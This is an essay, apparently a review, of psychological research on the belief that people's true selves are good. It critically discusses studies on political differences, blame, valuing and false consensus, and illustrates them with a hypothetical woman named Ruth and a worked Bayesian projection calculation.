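Newman and colleagues wanted to show that people's moral values shape these judgments, but they measured people's politics. They couldn't assign people to be liberal or conservative, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the results. A general tendency to give high ratings can't fully explain them, because it would make one group's ratings higher for all the changes, whereas each group gave higher ratings than the other to the changes its own side favored. Differences in factual beliefs are harder to rule out.

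In the stories about sexuality and religion, a factual belief that goes with the reader's politics could produce the pattern that observer-relativity predicts. A liberal reader may think that sexual orientation is inborn and doesn't change. She could then reject the idea that something deep within a gay man was always calling him to be heterosexual, without relying on any view about which orientation is better. Many religious believers think that God really does call people, so they may agree with the statement about a conversion because they take "calling" literally.

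The political stories each describe a change in only one direction, unlike Omar's, which was told in both. No participant read about a straight man who comes to live as a gay man or a believer who loses her faith. If liberals also gave low ratings to a change from heterosexuality to homosexuality, that would suggest they believe orientation doesn't change, whereas high ratings would be better explained by their values.

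Loyalty to a political side is another possible explanation. A conservative might rate the turn to patriotism highly because he thinks patriotism is good, or because he recognises it as something his own side stands for. These reasons usually go together, but only the first would be evidence of moral judgment. *Reply to decision letter #174* records that Andrew Christy, a psychologist who reviewed the plan for the replication, suggested asking readers how morally good each political change was. This would test whether liberals saw the liberal changes as improvements and conservatives the conservative ones.

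Lee and Feldman called this a great suggestion, but they added a question about whether each change was liberal or conservative. The answers confirm that readers recognised the politics of the stories, but don't show whether they approved of the changes. The summary by Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organised the review, describes changes aligned with participants' "moral/political views". That phrase treats moral and political views as equivalent, an inference that nobody tested directly.

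The answers to the added question offer a clue, however. On a scale from −100 (entirely conservative) to 100 (entirely liberal), readers put the change of mind on global warming at 60, the turn from sexism at 56, the end of the clinic vandalism at 51 and the turn to generosity at 34. They rated the conservative changes as less political, with patriotism at −41, religion at −40, heterosexuality at −36 and monogamy at −22. If readers had been responding out of loyalty to their political side, the stories that looked most political should have divided them most. But the liberal stories looked more political and divided readers less. Even if a general habit of giving high ratings hid some of the division over the liberal stories, by the calculation above it was no larger than the division over the conservative ones. This evidence is indirect and comes from averages over a few stories, but it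 favours approval over loyalty as the explanation.

The wording of the question is another weakness. It asked readers to agree or disagree with a statement that described an inner calling. People tend to agree with statements that researchers show them, so the question probably raised all the ratings. Readers also had no way to say that a change had taken somebody away from his true self. When extremely liberal readers gave conservative changes 4.34, they may have meant that nothing deep lay behind those changes, or that the changes went against something deep. Christy thought the wording was convoluted and proposed asking whether the person was now closer to his true self or farther from it. Lee and Feldman kept the original structure so that their study would remain a close replication, and adopted only his smaller suggestion to replace the word "oneself".

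These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, because a leading question can't by itself make liberals and conservatives lean in opposite directions. But the results leave it uncertain how much of the lean comes from moral approval, and the argument about Ruth's friends depends on that.

### Personal standards and shared ones

A reader might connect a change with the true self because she approves of it herself, or because she believes most people do. Lee and Feldman's question about social norms, which they also asked about the political stories, is relevant to this distinction. They had no firm prediction. If morality is something people share, a person who conforms might seem truer to herself, but defying the norms can also look authentic because it suggests that someone goes her own way.

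For all eight political stories, readers who thought a change fitted social norms tended to give it a higher true-self rating, but the relationship was weak, with correlations between .10 and .30. The correlation was .21 across the four liberal changes and .16 across the four conservative ones. Even a correlation of .30 means that perceived norms account for only 9% of the variation in ratings, and at .10 they account for 1%. In the forced choice about characters like Omar, there was no relationship.

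A single shared standard couldn't have produced the political split, because the participants were all Americans reading the same stories and would have given similar answers. But people consult norms as they perceive them. A liberal whose friends are all liberal may think that believing in equality between the sexes is normal, and a conservative in a devout town may think the same of going to church. Part of what looks like a personal standard could then be each reader's idea of the common one. Researchers could test this by comparing liberals and conservatives who perceive the norms in the same way and seeing how much of the split remained.

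Lee and Feldman point out that their norm results are only correlations, so the influence could also run the other way, with people adjusting their idea of what is normal to suit what they want to believe about the true self. For most of the stories about plainly good and bad changes, ratings of morality and ratings of norms correlated between .40 and .70. Correlations this high make it hard to separate people's views of what is right from their views of what is usual with a questionnaire.

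Comparisons between cultures might be a better test. Strohminger and colleagues predict that cultures that disagree about what is good will also disagree about what belongs to the true self, while still agreeing that it draws people towards the good. The four-country comparison didn't test this, because almost anyone would agree which changes in its stories were improvements. American liberals and conservatives aren't separate cultures in the usual sense, but they disagree about whether some changes are improvements, and their ratings differ as the prediction requires.

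It makes some difference to Ruth whether her aunt relies on her own opinion or on what everyone in the family's community thinks. Neither standard comes from Ruth herself, but she at least grew up among the community's opinions. Her aunt's own opinion may be less connected to her.

### A belief against a desire

All the people in these stories change, whereas Ruth has two conflicting attitudes at the same time. Newman and colleagues' third study is closer to her situation. It describes a man who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men.

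The case resembles that of Mark Pierpont, who began by handing out tracts in gay bars and became an important figure in the evangelical effort to "cure" gay people (Knobe, 2011). In the experiment, liberals considered the man's attraction part of his true self, and conservatives did not. This supports Knobe's suggestion that people judge who someone really is partly by which lives they think are worth living.

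This result tells against two simple theories of how people make these judgments. One is that people identify the true self with feelings and urges, which come unbidden and are hard to fake. This theory has some support. Strohminger and colleagues note a general tendency to treat feelings as closer to the self than cooler states of mind, and Practical Ethics reports Knobe's view that most members of the public would find the real Pierpont in his desires. But if everyone judged this way, conservatives too would have placed the attraction in the true self. The other theory is that people identify the true self with considered values, as most philosophers do in such cases. In that case, liberals would have left the attraction out.

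Liberals and conservatives might also disagree because liberals trust feelings and conservatives trust principles, whatever those feelings and principles are. That would explain the disagreement without anyone applying their own values. The way to rule this out is to reverse the roles, with a man who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but feels disgust at it. A liberal who always sided with feelings would have to say that the disgust reflected the man's true self. Newman and colleagues conclude that the tendency to see the true self as good doesn't depend on whether a belief or a feeling lies behind the behaviour. According to Strohminger and colleagues, people count either one as part of the true self if they think it is good.

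Ruth's case can be reversed in the same way, so that she sincerely believes in living her own life but feels a steady pull to stay at home and do as her parents wish. The friend who sided with her longing in the original case would probably now say that the belief was the real Ruth and the pull was only guilt. The friend would have kept her opinion about how Ruth should live but changed her theory of what makes an attitude deep, from feeling to conviction, and she might well not notice the change.

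The third study's evidence is also limited because it again relies on people's politics and on a subject where the two camps disagree about causes. Someone who thinks that sexual orientation is inborn and religion is taught has a reason to put the attraction in the true self even if she has no preference between the two ways of life. Nobody has comparable views about an inborn wish to be an architect, so the split over Ruth might be smaller.

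Lee and Feldman did not repeat this study, partly because it involves religion, which they considered a more sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. That choice is understandable, but it means the larger and more careful replication supports only the stories about change. A fast-changing subject could even provide a better test. If people judge true selves by their own values, conservatives who have come to accept homosexuality should now be more willing than other conservatives to see the man's attraction as part of his true self.

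## Effects on judgments of what others value and when they are to blame

In everyday life, Ruth's friends are less likely to discuss which part of her is her true self than what she really values, whether she would be happy as an architect, and how much she deserves blame if she defies her parents. People answer these last three questions partly according to whether they approve of what the person is doing, even though the first two, at least, seem to be only about the person's psychology.

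Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, collected four patterns of this kind from earlier research. They call them asymmetries because people answer differently about good and bad conduct even when the stories give the same psychological facts. They proposed that all four arise from one belief, that everyone has a good true self. To test this, they added a question about the true self to the earlier researchers' stories. They reused those stories so that they couldn't tailor them to their own hypothesis.

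### What a person values

People want many things they don't value. A frustrated parent may want to treat her child fairly and sometimes want to scream at him, but we would say she values only the fairness. Philosophers usually explain the difference by what she thinks on reflection. Michael Smith holds that a person values only what she believes to be good, and David Lewis holds that she values only what she desires to desire. On both accounts, an observer can find out what she values without deciding whether she is right to value it.

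Knobe and Roedder (2009) used two stories about a man called Jim to test whether ordinary people use the word this way. In one, Jim believes in racial equality, like most people around him, but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination and acts on it. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, he lives in a very racist culture and believes he should favour his own race, but sometimes feels a pull toward equality and acts on it. In both stories, he wishes the pull would go away.

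In their first experiment, Newman and colleagues gave each of 54 undergraduates one of these stories. Participants rated how much they agreed that "despite his conscious beliefs" Jim actually values equality (or discrimination), and then said whether his true self, his feelings and his beliefs were drawing him toward it. The table shows the average ratings, with the original scale reversed so that 9 means strong agreement.

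| Statement | Pull toward equality | Pull toward discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim values it | 5.59 | 3.37 |
| His true self draws him to it | 5.93 | 4.37 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 6.07 | 5.78 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 3.67 | 3.41 |

The last two rows show that readers understood the stories. They thought that the pull came from Jim's feelings and mostly not from his beliefs, about equally in both versions. If they had used "values" as Smith or Lewis does, they would have denied that he valued either thing, because he rejects the pull both times. In fact, they denied that he valued discrimination but leaned slightly toward saying that he valued equality, which he sincerely believes to be wrong.

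This judgment matters most for Ruth. An observer who admires independence and reasons as these students did could say that she values the career, whatever she sincerely says about obedience. But the experiment didn't compare observers with opposing values, and presumably almost all the students preferred equality. We can only infer that Ruth's friend and her aunt would disagree about what she values, by combining this result with the split between liberals and conservatives over the true self.

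### What a mediation analysis can establish

The true-self ratings differed between the two stories in the same direction as the ratings of what Jim values. Newman and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether the difference in true-self ratings accounts for the difference in valuing ratings. This method checks how much of the gap in valuing ratings remains among readers who gave similar true-self ratings. If the gap shrinks, the true-self ratings statistically "mediate" it. Of the three possible mediators, only the true-self ratings accounted for a reliable part of the gap.

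Beliefs about Jim's true self accounted for a fairly modest part of the gap between the two stories. In the published path diagram, the standardised gap falls from .50 to .34 when the analysis includes the other ratings, so about two thirds of it remains. A single question is a crude measure of these beliefs, and a better measure might have explained more. With 54 participants, the size of the mediated part is also very uncertain.

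A more basic problem is that the study can't show that beliefs about Jim's true self caused the judgments about his values. Students were randomly assigned to stories, so we can be confident that the stories caused the differences in both ratings, but their beliefs about Jim's true self were not randomly assigned. The analysis assumes, without being able to test it, that these beliefs came before the judgments about values, yet participants answered the question about values first. Three other explanations would produce much the same numbers. A student who had just said that Jim values equality may have reasoned that anything he values must belong to his true self. Approval of equality may also have raised both ratings without either one influencing the other. Or students may have understood "actually values" and "who he really is deep down" to mean nearly the same thing.

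### Happiness, weakness of will and blame

In the second experiment, 161 adults read stories and rated how happy the characters were. In one pair of stories, Maria feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life, which she spends either caring for her children or chasing celebrities and neglecting her old friends. Other pairs included one about a nurse who either helps patients or poisons them. On a seven-point scale, readers rated characters with good lives 6.25 for happiness and characters with bad lives 5.21, although every character felt equally cheerful. They were also more likely to think that a character with a bad life felt very differently deep down than one with a good life (5.35 against 3.93).

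These ratings fitted a chain in which readers disapprove of a life, infer hidden dissatisfaction, and so judge the person less happy. Newman and colleagues also tested the chain with its two middle steps swapped, and it didn't fit. This is some evidence about the order of the steps, but the questions about the true self and happiness are very similar. Someone who thinks Maria feels quite different underneath has more or less said that she isn't really happy, so we would expect one answer to predict the other.

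To study weakness of will, the team used the stories about a hired killer and a robber that De Freitas and colleagues later gave to misanthropes. Like the misanthropes, the 139 readers rated the man as weaker when he went back to crime (an average of 5.73 on a nine-point scale) than when he gave in to his conscience (2.74). Accounting for their true-self ratings reduced the standardised gap only from .66 to .60. Readers tended to disagree that the man had gone against his true self in either case, though they disagreed less about the crime (3.42) than about the act of conscience (2.67). Most of the asymmetry must have another source. Calling someone weak is a criticism, and people may not want to criticise a killer for not killing.

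The fourth experiment was about impulsive acts. In one story, a man smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, either calmly or in overwhelming anger. In another, a man gives his only jacket to a homeless man on a freezing day, either deliberately or in overwhelming sympathy. The averages below, on nine-point scales, come from 327 readers of these and similar stories.

| Act | Blame or praise | Reflects his true self |
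|---|---|---|
| Bad, deliberate | 7.93 | 7.11 |
| Bad, impulsive | 7.24 | 6.11 |
| Good, deliberate | 6.96 | 7.18 |
| Good, impulsive | 6.66 | 7.14 |

Anger reduced the blame, but sympathy didn't reliably reduce the praise. The true-self ratings followed this pattern and accounted for it better than an older explanation, that people ask whether the man wanted to have the impulse. However, the difference between the two reductions, which the analysis was meant to explain, was weak in this sample and not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .08).

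The table also shows a limit to the good-true-self effect. Readers thought deliberate theft and vandalism reflected the true self about as much as deliberate kindness did. They saw bad conduct as less reflective of the true self only when the story included something else to blame, in this case an uncontrollable emotion.

### Telling readers that someone is evil deep down

To get better evidence about cause, Newman and colleagues ran a fifth experiment that varied what 570 participants were told about a man's true self. Participants learned that the man, John, was either "fundamentally evil" at his core but sometimes did good things, or fundamentally good but sometimes did bad things. Each participant then read one of the earlier stories with John as the main character.

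Readers who had read about the evil John gave higher ratings overall. They were more willing to say that he was happy living a bad life, that he deserved blame for a bad impulse, that he showed weakness when he failed to carry out a crime, and that he valued discrimination. This helps with the question of order, because the information about the true self came first here. It also counts against the idea that people avoid calling bad people happy so as not to seem to approve of them. On that view, the evil John should have received the lowest happiness ratings, but his were higher than the good John's.

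The effects were 0.53 standard deviations for happiness, 0.35 for blame, 0.16 for weakness of will and 0.10 for valuing, although these differences in size were not reliable. With about 70 readers in each group, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.4 for the valuing effect, which includes zero. So the causal evidence is weakest for valuing, the judgment on which the argument about Ruth depends.

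The descriptions of John also differed in more than his true self. The evil John never felt remorse about this period of his life and went on to pursue evil in every way he could, while the good John regretted it. A reader could take these facts as evidence of what he had valued at the time, so it is puzzling that the valuing ratings differed so little. Newman and colleagues suspect that people keep looking for some good in a character who is called evil, as happens with Darth Vader in *Star Wars*. Yet when participants rated John's true self directly, the two groups were almost four points apart on a seven-point scale, so they had accepted most of what they read.

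### Explaining bad conduct by circumstances

Cullen argues in *When do circumstances excuse?* (2018) that when people are reluctant to attribute bad conduct to someone's true self, they attribute it to the person's situation instead. According to his "mismatch hypothesis", observers favour situational explanations to the extent that they think the act is immoral but the person is good underneath.

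His first study used a story about Mark, a Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong and has vowed to stay celibate. After a fight with his father and a bottle of wine, Mark has sex with his friend Bill. Participants rated four explanations about Mark himself, such as that he is gay, and four about his situation, such as the influence of new friends. Among 364 people, those with more negative attitudes to gay men rated the situational explanations higher (a correlation of .45) and the explanations about Mark himself lower (.32). They were also less inclined to think the encounter showed who he really was.

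Cullen's second study tested whether hostile participants simply believed that Mark was the kind of man who would sleep with Bill only under pressure. Cullen told some readers that Mark was often attracted to men and others that he rarely was. The second group thought him less likely to sleep with Bill again, but they rated the situational explanations much the same as everyone else did. Attitudes to homosexuality still predicted the ratings. In India, 202 participants had much more negative attitudes than the Americans and also relied much more on circumstances, but nationality made no further difference once Cullen had taken attitudes into account.

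Cullen slightly overstates the case in concluding that people's moral attitudes predict how they explain an act far better than their beliefs about its causes do. Readers who learned that Mark was rarely attracted to men became less willing to say that he acted because he was gay or because he was attracted to men, so they made some use of the facts. It is also hard to compare the effect of an attitude to homosexuality formed over a lifetime with the effect of two added sentences.

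Further studies found the same link between people's attitudes and how they explained a student's abortion and a young woman's conversion to Islam. The conversion study measured attitudes with questions about Muslims in general, including whether they are dirty or less intelligent, so it may have measured contempt for a group more than any view that converting is wrong.

A study about slavery gives better evidence that true-self beliefs are involved. Cullen described a man in the early nineteenth-century United States who either kept and mistreated slaves or worked on the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape. Some readers also learned that he had been adopted as a baby from the other part of the country and would have lived a morally opposite life if his birth parents had raised him. Learning this reduced readers' blame for the slave owner by 0.61 standard deviations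 and their belief that his conduct reflected his true self by 0.73. It made no meaningful difference to their praise for the rescuer or to how far they thought the rescues reflected his true self. Different participants judged responsibility and the true self, so the similar pattern in the two judgments can't come from individuals trying to keep their answers consistent, as it might in the mediation studies.

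### How partisans explain the other side

In Cullen's last study, a character named Sam voted either liberal or conservative, and either followed his parents' politics or broke with them. The analysis covered 295 liberal and 193 conservative participants. They rated the explanation that Sam was raised that way if he voted as his parents did, or that he voted from his most cherished values if he had broken with them.

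Liberals and conservatives each attributed the rival ideology more to upbringing than the other group did. Compared with liberals, conservatives gave upbringing 0.54 points more weight when Sam was a liberal from a liberal family, and 0.65 points less when he was a conservative from a conservative family. Conservatives were also 1.2 points less willing than liberals to say that someone who rejected his parents' conservatism for liberalism acted on his values, but the two groups agreed almost exactly about someone who made the opposite change. Cullen suggests that loyalty to parents matters more to conservatives, so they object both to the convert's liberal politics and to his defiance of his parents. Ruth's aunt might react this way if Ruth left for architecture school, and decide that somebody had put the idea into her head.

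Someone who abandons his family's politics usually has strong reasons, so his vote should reveal more about his values than the vote of someone who kept them. Participants recognised this to some extent, since they thought Sam's vote reflected his true self 0.64 points more when he had broken with his family. Whether Sam shared the participant's own politics had a larger effect (0.92 points).

The study doesn't quite show that partisans prefer circumstances to values when they explain a rival's vote, because no participant rated both explanations for the same Sam. The evidence that true-self beliefs produced the pattern is mixed. The mediated effect was clear among the converts, but across all the stories its interval included zero until Cullen removed 13 outlying answers in an exploratory analysis.

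### Good true selves for members of other groups

Because people explain away a rival's conduct, they may still think well of the rival. *Deep down my enemy is good* (De Freitas and Cikara, 2018) reports three experiments on this with Americans. The researchers ran the first experiment two months after the San Bernardino shootings, according to Pacific Standard. Its 613 participants read about men with Arab or traditionally American names who behaved well or badly, and credited both groups with equally good true selves.

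In the second experiment, with 759 people, thinking about a character's true self reduced participants' bias in favour of their own group. It did so partly by making them warmer toward outsiders and partly by making them cooler toward their own group, apparently by reminding them that their own people have faults too.

In the third experiment, 678 participants each divided a 50-cent bonus between the American Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent. The American charity got most of the money, but the Syrian one received significantly more when participants answered the true-self question before dividing the bonus. This is better evidence than a change in attitudes alone, but a choice about 50 cents, made minutes after the question, is weak evidence that hostility would fall for long or when more was at stake.

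These outsiders differed from the participants in ethnicity, and nothing in the report of the experiments suggests that they held opposing moral views. It is easier to believe that a stranger with an Arab name is kind at heart than to believe it of someone whose considered convictions seem cruel. People in political disputes also often suspect the worst of the other side, and someone can think her opponents are decent deep down and still expect them to despise her. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions* cites a national survey in which Democrats and Republicans overestimated by 186% how much the other side dehumanised them.

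### Charity and taking people at their word

An observer who believes that people's true selves are good can condemn what someone does without giving up on the person. Cullen speculates that this once helped people repair useful relationships after punishing a serious wrong. The experiments on generosity suggest a small benefit of the same kind today.

An observer who is sure that an opponent shares her values underneath may stop treating his stated convictions as convictions. In her eyes, his bad choices can't come from his values, so he may seem to be acting "in bad faith" when, as Cullen puts it, he is "really pursuing" his deepest commitments. She then has less reason to answer his arguments, and coercion may look like a way of helping him. Cullen connects this with the treatments, including electric shocks, that doctors once used to "repair" gay men. People who thought that abuse, neglect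 or demons had caused a man's homosexuality could believe they were rescuing him from it.

The evidence for the benefit is direct but slight. The evidence for the harm is less direct, because Cullen measured how people explained conduct and didn't test whether they would refuse to listen to someone or force him to change. It is plausible that they would, and the history fits this, but no experiment has shown it yet.

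How the two compare probably depends on what the person thinks of his own conduct. If a man joined in mistreating someone because his friends pressed him to, and is ashamed of it, blaming the pressure is kind and agrees with his own account. Ruth isn't ashamed of putting her parents first. When her friend says that this is only her upbringing, the friend thinks well of Ruth but ignores what Ruth has told her. The friend could also be charitable by supposing that Ruth believes what she says and has reasons that deserve an answer. Observers seem capable of this even across a political divide, since the liberals in Cullen's research were as willing as the conservatives to say that a convert to conservatism had based his vote on his most cherished values.

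## Whether the pattern is an error, part of the concept or a reasonable guess

When Ruth's friend says that the would-be architect is the real Ruth, the friend may be mistaken, may be giving an opinion about how Ruth should live, or may be making a reasonable guess about someone whose mind she can't observe. To decide between these, we need to know why people expect a true self to be good by their own standards, and whether there is a true self to be wrong about.

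Psychologists have four main explanations for the pattern. People may imagine a hidden essence in everyone, the idea of a true self may already contain a value judgment, people may believe what suits them, or they may be reasoning from their own case. More than one of these could be right.

### A hidden essence

Psychological essentialism is the tendency to assume that a thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. Most people would still consider a lion a lion if it lost its mane and lived among sheep, because they think something inside it hasn't changed. If people think of individuals in the same way, they will look for a nature beneath what Ruth says and does.

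In *Why Do People Believe in a "True Self"?*, Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian (2019) tested this idea with eight studies. In the first four, participants thought of the true self as people usually think of essences: it can't change, it comes from within and knowing it tells you a lot about the person. In the fifth, people who believed in true selves also tended to hold other essentialist beliefs. The last three were experiments in which the researchers changed participants' essentialist beliefs about something other than the self, and their belief in true selves changed too. These experiments are the best evidence of the eight studies because they show that essentialist beliefs affect belief in true selves, not just that the two are correlated.

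Lee and Feldman cited the eight studies to explain why people believe that true selves are good. Christy, who was reviewing their replication, objected that his team had examined only the belief that true selves exist (*Reply to decision letter #372*). He credits De Freitas, Cikara and others (2017) with the further suggestion that essentialist thinking somehow makes people see true selves as good.

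That suggestion relies on research, described by Strohminger and colleagues, in which participants thought that nations, rock bands, universities, scientific papers and conferences kept more of their identity when they improved than when they got worse. If people see essences in general as good, we need no special theory about persons. This would also explain why people see goodness in strangers' true selves as well as their own, since how someone thinks about essences shouldn't depend on whose essence it is.

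But the evidence about conferences is ambiguous. Someone who says that a conference is no longer itself after a bad year may only mean that it has stopped being what such a conference ought to be, without having a hidden nature in mind. Cullen makes a related objection. He thinks essentialism can explain why people divide a person into a deep and a superficial part, but finds it "less satisfying" as an explanation of why they credit members of stigmatised groups with good values deep down. If the answer is that people see all essences as good, we still need to explain why they see essences that way.

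People also sometimes imagine essences that are bad. In the online discussion of the review by Strohminger and colleagues, Umbres pointed to how people have denigrated the Roma and the Jews. Strohminger replied in Cognition and Culture that racists might concede, if pressed, that members of these groups are good deep down. She added that if people do see some groups as thoroughly bad, this is an important limit on the general tendency. That seems reasonable, but essentialism alone doesn't predict where the limit should fall or explain why liberals and conservatives disagree about the same man's true self.

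### A judgment of value in the concept itself

Suppose a man works in a laboratory, publishes papers and invents his data. A colleague might say that he isn't a true scientist, without disputing any fact about his job. "True" here refers to what a scientist ought to care about. Perhaps "true self" works in a similar way, so that anyone who calls something part of Ruth's true self is already saying something in its favour. Her friend would then be using a term that applies, at least partly, to what is good in Ruth, rather than inferring that Ruth is good underneath.

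This account fits Knobe's suggestion about which lives are worth living, and Cullen's story about Mark, the celibate Christian, supports it. Most readers agreed that Mark did not reflectively endorse his attraction to men, but they differed greatly over whether his encounter with Bill showed who he was. Cullen concludes that people treat what a person reflectively endorses as only a clue to his true self, and discount it when they disapprove of what he endorses. In his view, no other value-free fact about someone's psychology fully captures the concept of a true self either.

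Research on psychopathy points the same way. Most people say that losing moral traits would change a person more than losing anything else. According to Strohminger and colleagues, people with above-average psychopathy scores do not rank morality first, while those with very low scores give it special weight. The researchers suggest that a single rule covers these differences, namely that observers include in the true self whatever they themselves value. The rule also fits the misanthropes, who may expect little of people but still value goodness.

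Goodness can't be part of the strict definition of the true self. If it were, "John is evil at his core" would be a contradiction, like "John is a married bachelor". Readers understood the statement and mostly accepted it. They also attributed about half of the bad changes in the vignettes to the true self.

The 2014 research raises a further difficulty. It also included the reversed case of a man who morally approves of same-sex couples but feels repulsed by them. Many participants considered both his moral approval and his disgust part of his true self, and Strohminger and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't always think of the true self as unified. Presumably some of these participants disliked the disgust but still considered it part of his true self.

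A more modest version of the account survives these objections. Goodness may be one of several things people consider, along with how long an attitude has lasted and what caused it. This version fits the evidence better but is harder to test, because nearly any answer will fit some mixture of these considerations.

### Believing what it suits us to believe

Believing that people are good deep down is pleasant and probably makes them easier to trust. Psychologists call thinking "motivated" when people hold a view because they want or need to. If the good-true-self effect came from such a motive, it should be strongest when people judge themselves and those they depend on, and weakest when they judge people they fear or dislike.

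Lee and Feldman's participants thought better of their own true selves than of the average person's, as a motivational explanation predicts, but most of its other predictions fail. Misanthropes showed the effect as clearly as other people, and Americans extended it equally to men with Arab-sounding names soon after the San Bernardino shootings, when many would have found it easier to think the worst of them. People also believe that conferences are good deep down, and it is hard to see what they gain from that.

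Cullen proposes a benefit that doesn't depend on what anyone now wishes. If two members of a village cooperate closely and each believes that the other shares his values, both will be largely right, and the belief helps them work together. People from different tribes often have conflicting values and interests. If each assumes that the other is like himself underneath, he will pay less attention to what the other actually wants. Cullen thinks this too might have been useful, because it would have kept our ancestors from making sacrifices for people who were unlikely to return them. Moral rules could then appear to apply to everyone while mostly serving the group.

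On this theory, people hold the belief because it helped their ancestors, regardless of what they want now, so the results for misanthropes and outsiders don't refute it. Cullen offers it as a supplement to essentialism and admits that such speculation is very hard to test. His village example also suggests a simpler possibility. If people mostly dealt with others who shared their values, they would usually have been right to assume that others shared them.

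### Reasoning from one's own case

A contributor to Cognition and Culture's discussion *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* argues that when people today lack full information about someone's deep moral sense, "the most rational bet" may be to assume that it matches their own.

Suppose Ruth's friend believes that choosing one's own work matters more than obeying one's parents, and she has no idea how many other people agree. She treats every share of the population, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. She then estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with her as one half.

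She now counts herself as one person drawn at random from that population. If 80% of people held her view, a random person would have an 80% chance of holding it, compared with an average of 50% across all the possible shares. By Bayes's rule, the fact that she holds the view makes the 80% hypothesis 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times as probable as before. It makes the 20% hypothesis 0.4 times as probable and rules out the hypothesis that nobody holds the view. Averaging over all the possible shares with these new weights gives a 2/3 chance that the next person agrees with her.

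If *k* out of *n* people in a random sample hold a value, the estimated probability that the next person holds it is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 2/3 when *k* and *n* are both 1. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, credit this approach to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who used it in 1989 to argue that much apparent projection is sound reasoning.

The value of one's own case falls quickly as other information comes in. If the friend learns that 40 out of 100 other people hold her view, the formula gives 41/102, or 40.2%, before she counts herself. Counting herself raises it to 42/103, or 40.8%, so her own conviction adds only about half a percentage point, even though it may feel like the strongest evidence she has.

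If the friend and the aunt know the views of the same *m* other people and differ only in their own values, their estimates should differ by 1/(*m* + 3).

| Other people whose views both know | Justified gap between their estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 points |
| 1 | 25.0 points |
| 3 | 16.7 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point |

These figures are based on the assumption that each observer is as typical as anyone else and that the other people are a random sample. If all the friend's acquaintances are independent-minded architects, she can follow the formula correctly and still get a bad answer.

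Dawes (1999) defends the basic principle. A person is by definition more likely to hold a common attitude than a rare one, so a single observation is some evidence of how common an attitude is. He complains that psychologists call this inference a "false consensus effect" when the observation is about oneself. They would presumably accept it from someone who tasted one grape from an unfamiliar bunch and expected the next to be similar.

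But the friend knows more about Ruth than about a random stranger, because Ruth has sincerely told her that obedience comes first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of people who really put obedience first would say so, and that 20% of people who really put independence first would also say obedience comes first because they misunderstand themselves. The friend began with odds of two to one that Ruth shared her view. Ruth's statement is four times as likely if she doesn't share it, so the odds become two to one against. The friend should now think it only 1/3 likely that Ruth agrees with her deep down. If the friend also knew about the 100 other people, the figure would be about 15%.

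The contributor to Cognition and Culture thinks that attributing one's own morality to someone could be the most rational guess even when that person loudly proclaims the opposite. By this calculation, that holds only if the person's words are nearly worthless as evidence or other people's views provide strong independent support. If the odds start at two to one in favor of the friend's view, it stops being the better guess once Ruth is more than twice as likely to make her statement if she means it than if she is mistaken about herself.

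### How much people project in practice

Research on false consensus began with people's estimates of what others do. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported four studies in which people thought their own responses were relatively common. In the best-known study, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow students would agree than students who refused did.

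Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, gives an everyday example. In one sample of shoppers, 42% had bought laundry detergent. Those who had bought it guessed that 69% of the others had too, while those who hadn't bought it guessed 29%. This 40-point gap is larger than the 33 points that two people could justify if they knew nothing about anyone else's shopping. Shoppers do know something about how often people buy detergent, so the gap they could justify should be even smaller.

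Krueger and Clement tried to separate reasonable projection from excessive projection. In their first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many adults would agree. For every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who didn't. Neither warning students about this bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate changed it.

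Projection helped the students, though their estimates were still only slightly accurate. The average correlation between estimated and actual agreement was .07, and it fell to .01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But the students projected too much. They tended to overestimate agreement more for statements they agreed with than for statements they didn't, a pattern Krueger and Clement call "truly false". They also projected to the same extent whether their own answers were typical or unusual, so students with unusual answers erred most.

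The third experiment shows the excess most clearly. It asked 222 students to estimate how many people had agreed to wear the sandwich board at Stanford. They then imagined meeting first one, then three and finally twenty participants in that study, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who wouldn't. After twenty unanimous strangers, the gap was still 14.9 points. Krueger and Clement put the justified gap at 4.55 points. (They count twenty observations in all. Treating the student's own choice as a twenty-first gives the 4.3 in the table above.)

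Another 97 people did the same task with red and blue chips in an urn. After they imagined drawing one blue chip, three quarters of them left their estimate at 50%, though the formula gives 67%. Most people therefore ignored a single chip, whereas people rely heavily on the single case of themselves. If the students in the social task projected because they understood that one observation is informative, the people in the chip task should have changed their estimates too. The students sometimes gave the answer a statistician would, but apparently for a different reason.

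Krueger and Clement's explanation is that people automatically associate themselves with what is normal. A motive to see oneself as normal may also play some part. One explanation of this kind is that people adjust their picture of others to justify a choice they have made. If so, they should project more when they choose before they estimate what others would choose, but FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* reports that a meta-analysis of earlier studies found no evidence of this.

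### Does projection explain the true self?

The inference account explains the Omar case rather well. Readers can't tell from the story which behaviour fits him better, so their general beliefs about people should decide their answer. Nearly all readers approve of the change for the better, and they would be right to guess that most other people do too.

The reasonable-guess explanation fits the political stories less well. Adult Americans know the views of far more than a hundred other Americans, and if they used this knowledge properly, a liberal and a conservative should give almost the same estimate of how likely a stranger is to value patriotism. But liberals' and conservatives' ratings of the true self clearly differed. We can't say how much of that difference was excessive, because a rating of 6 on a nine-point scale isn't a probability. Some of the difference could also come from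 people whose acquaintances mostly share their politics.

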